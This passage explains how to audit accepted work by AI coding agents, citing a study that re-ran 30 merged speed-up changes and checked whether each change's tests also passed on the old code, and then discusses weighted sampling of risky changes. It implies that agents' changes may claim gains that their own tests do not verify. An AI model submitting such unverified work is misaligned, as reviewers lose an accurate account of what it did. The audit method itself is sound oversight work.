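A better field measure is to re-examine a sample of accepted work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. The researchers ran the old and new versions side by side to compare their speed. They also ran each change's own tests on the old version, since a test that passes there wouldn't detect a later loss of the speedup.

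A purely random sample may contain too few failures to be useful. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, and missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can sample more of the changes it considers risky, then give them less weight in the calculation so that the result still represents all its work. It should keep some apparently safe changes in the sample, because it is least likely to find failures in those any other way.
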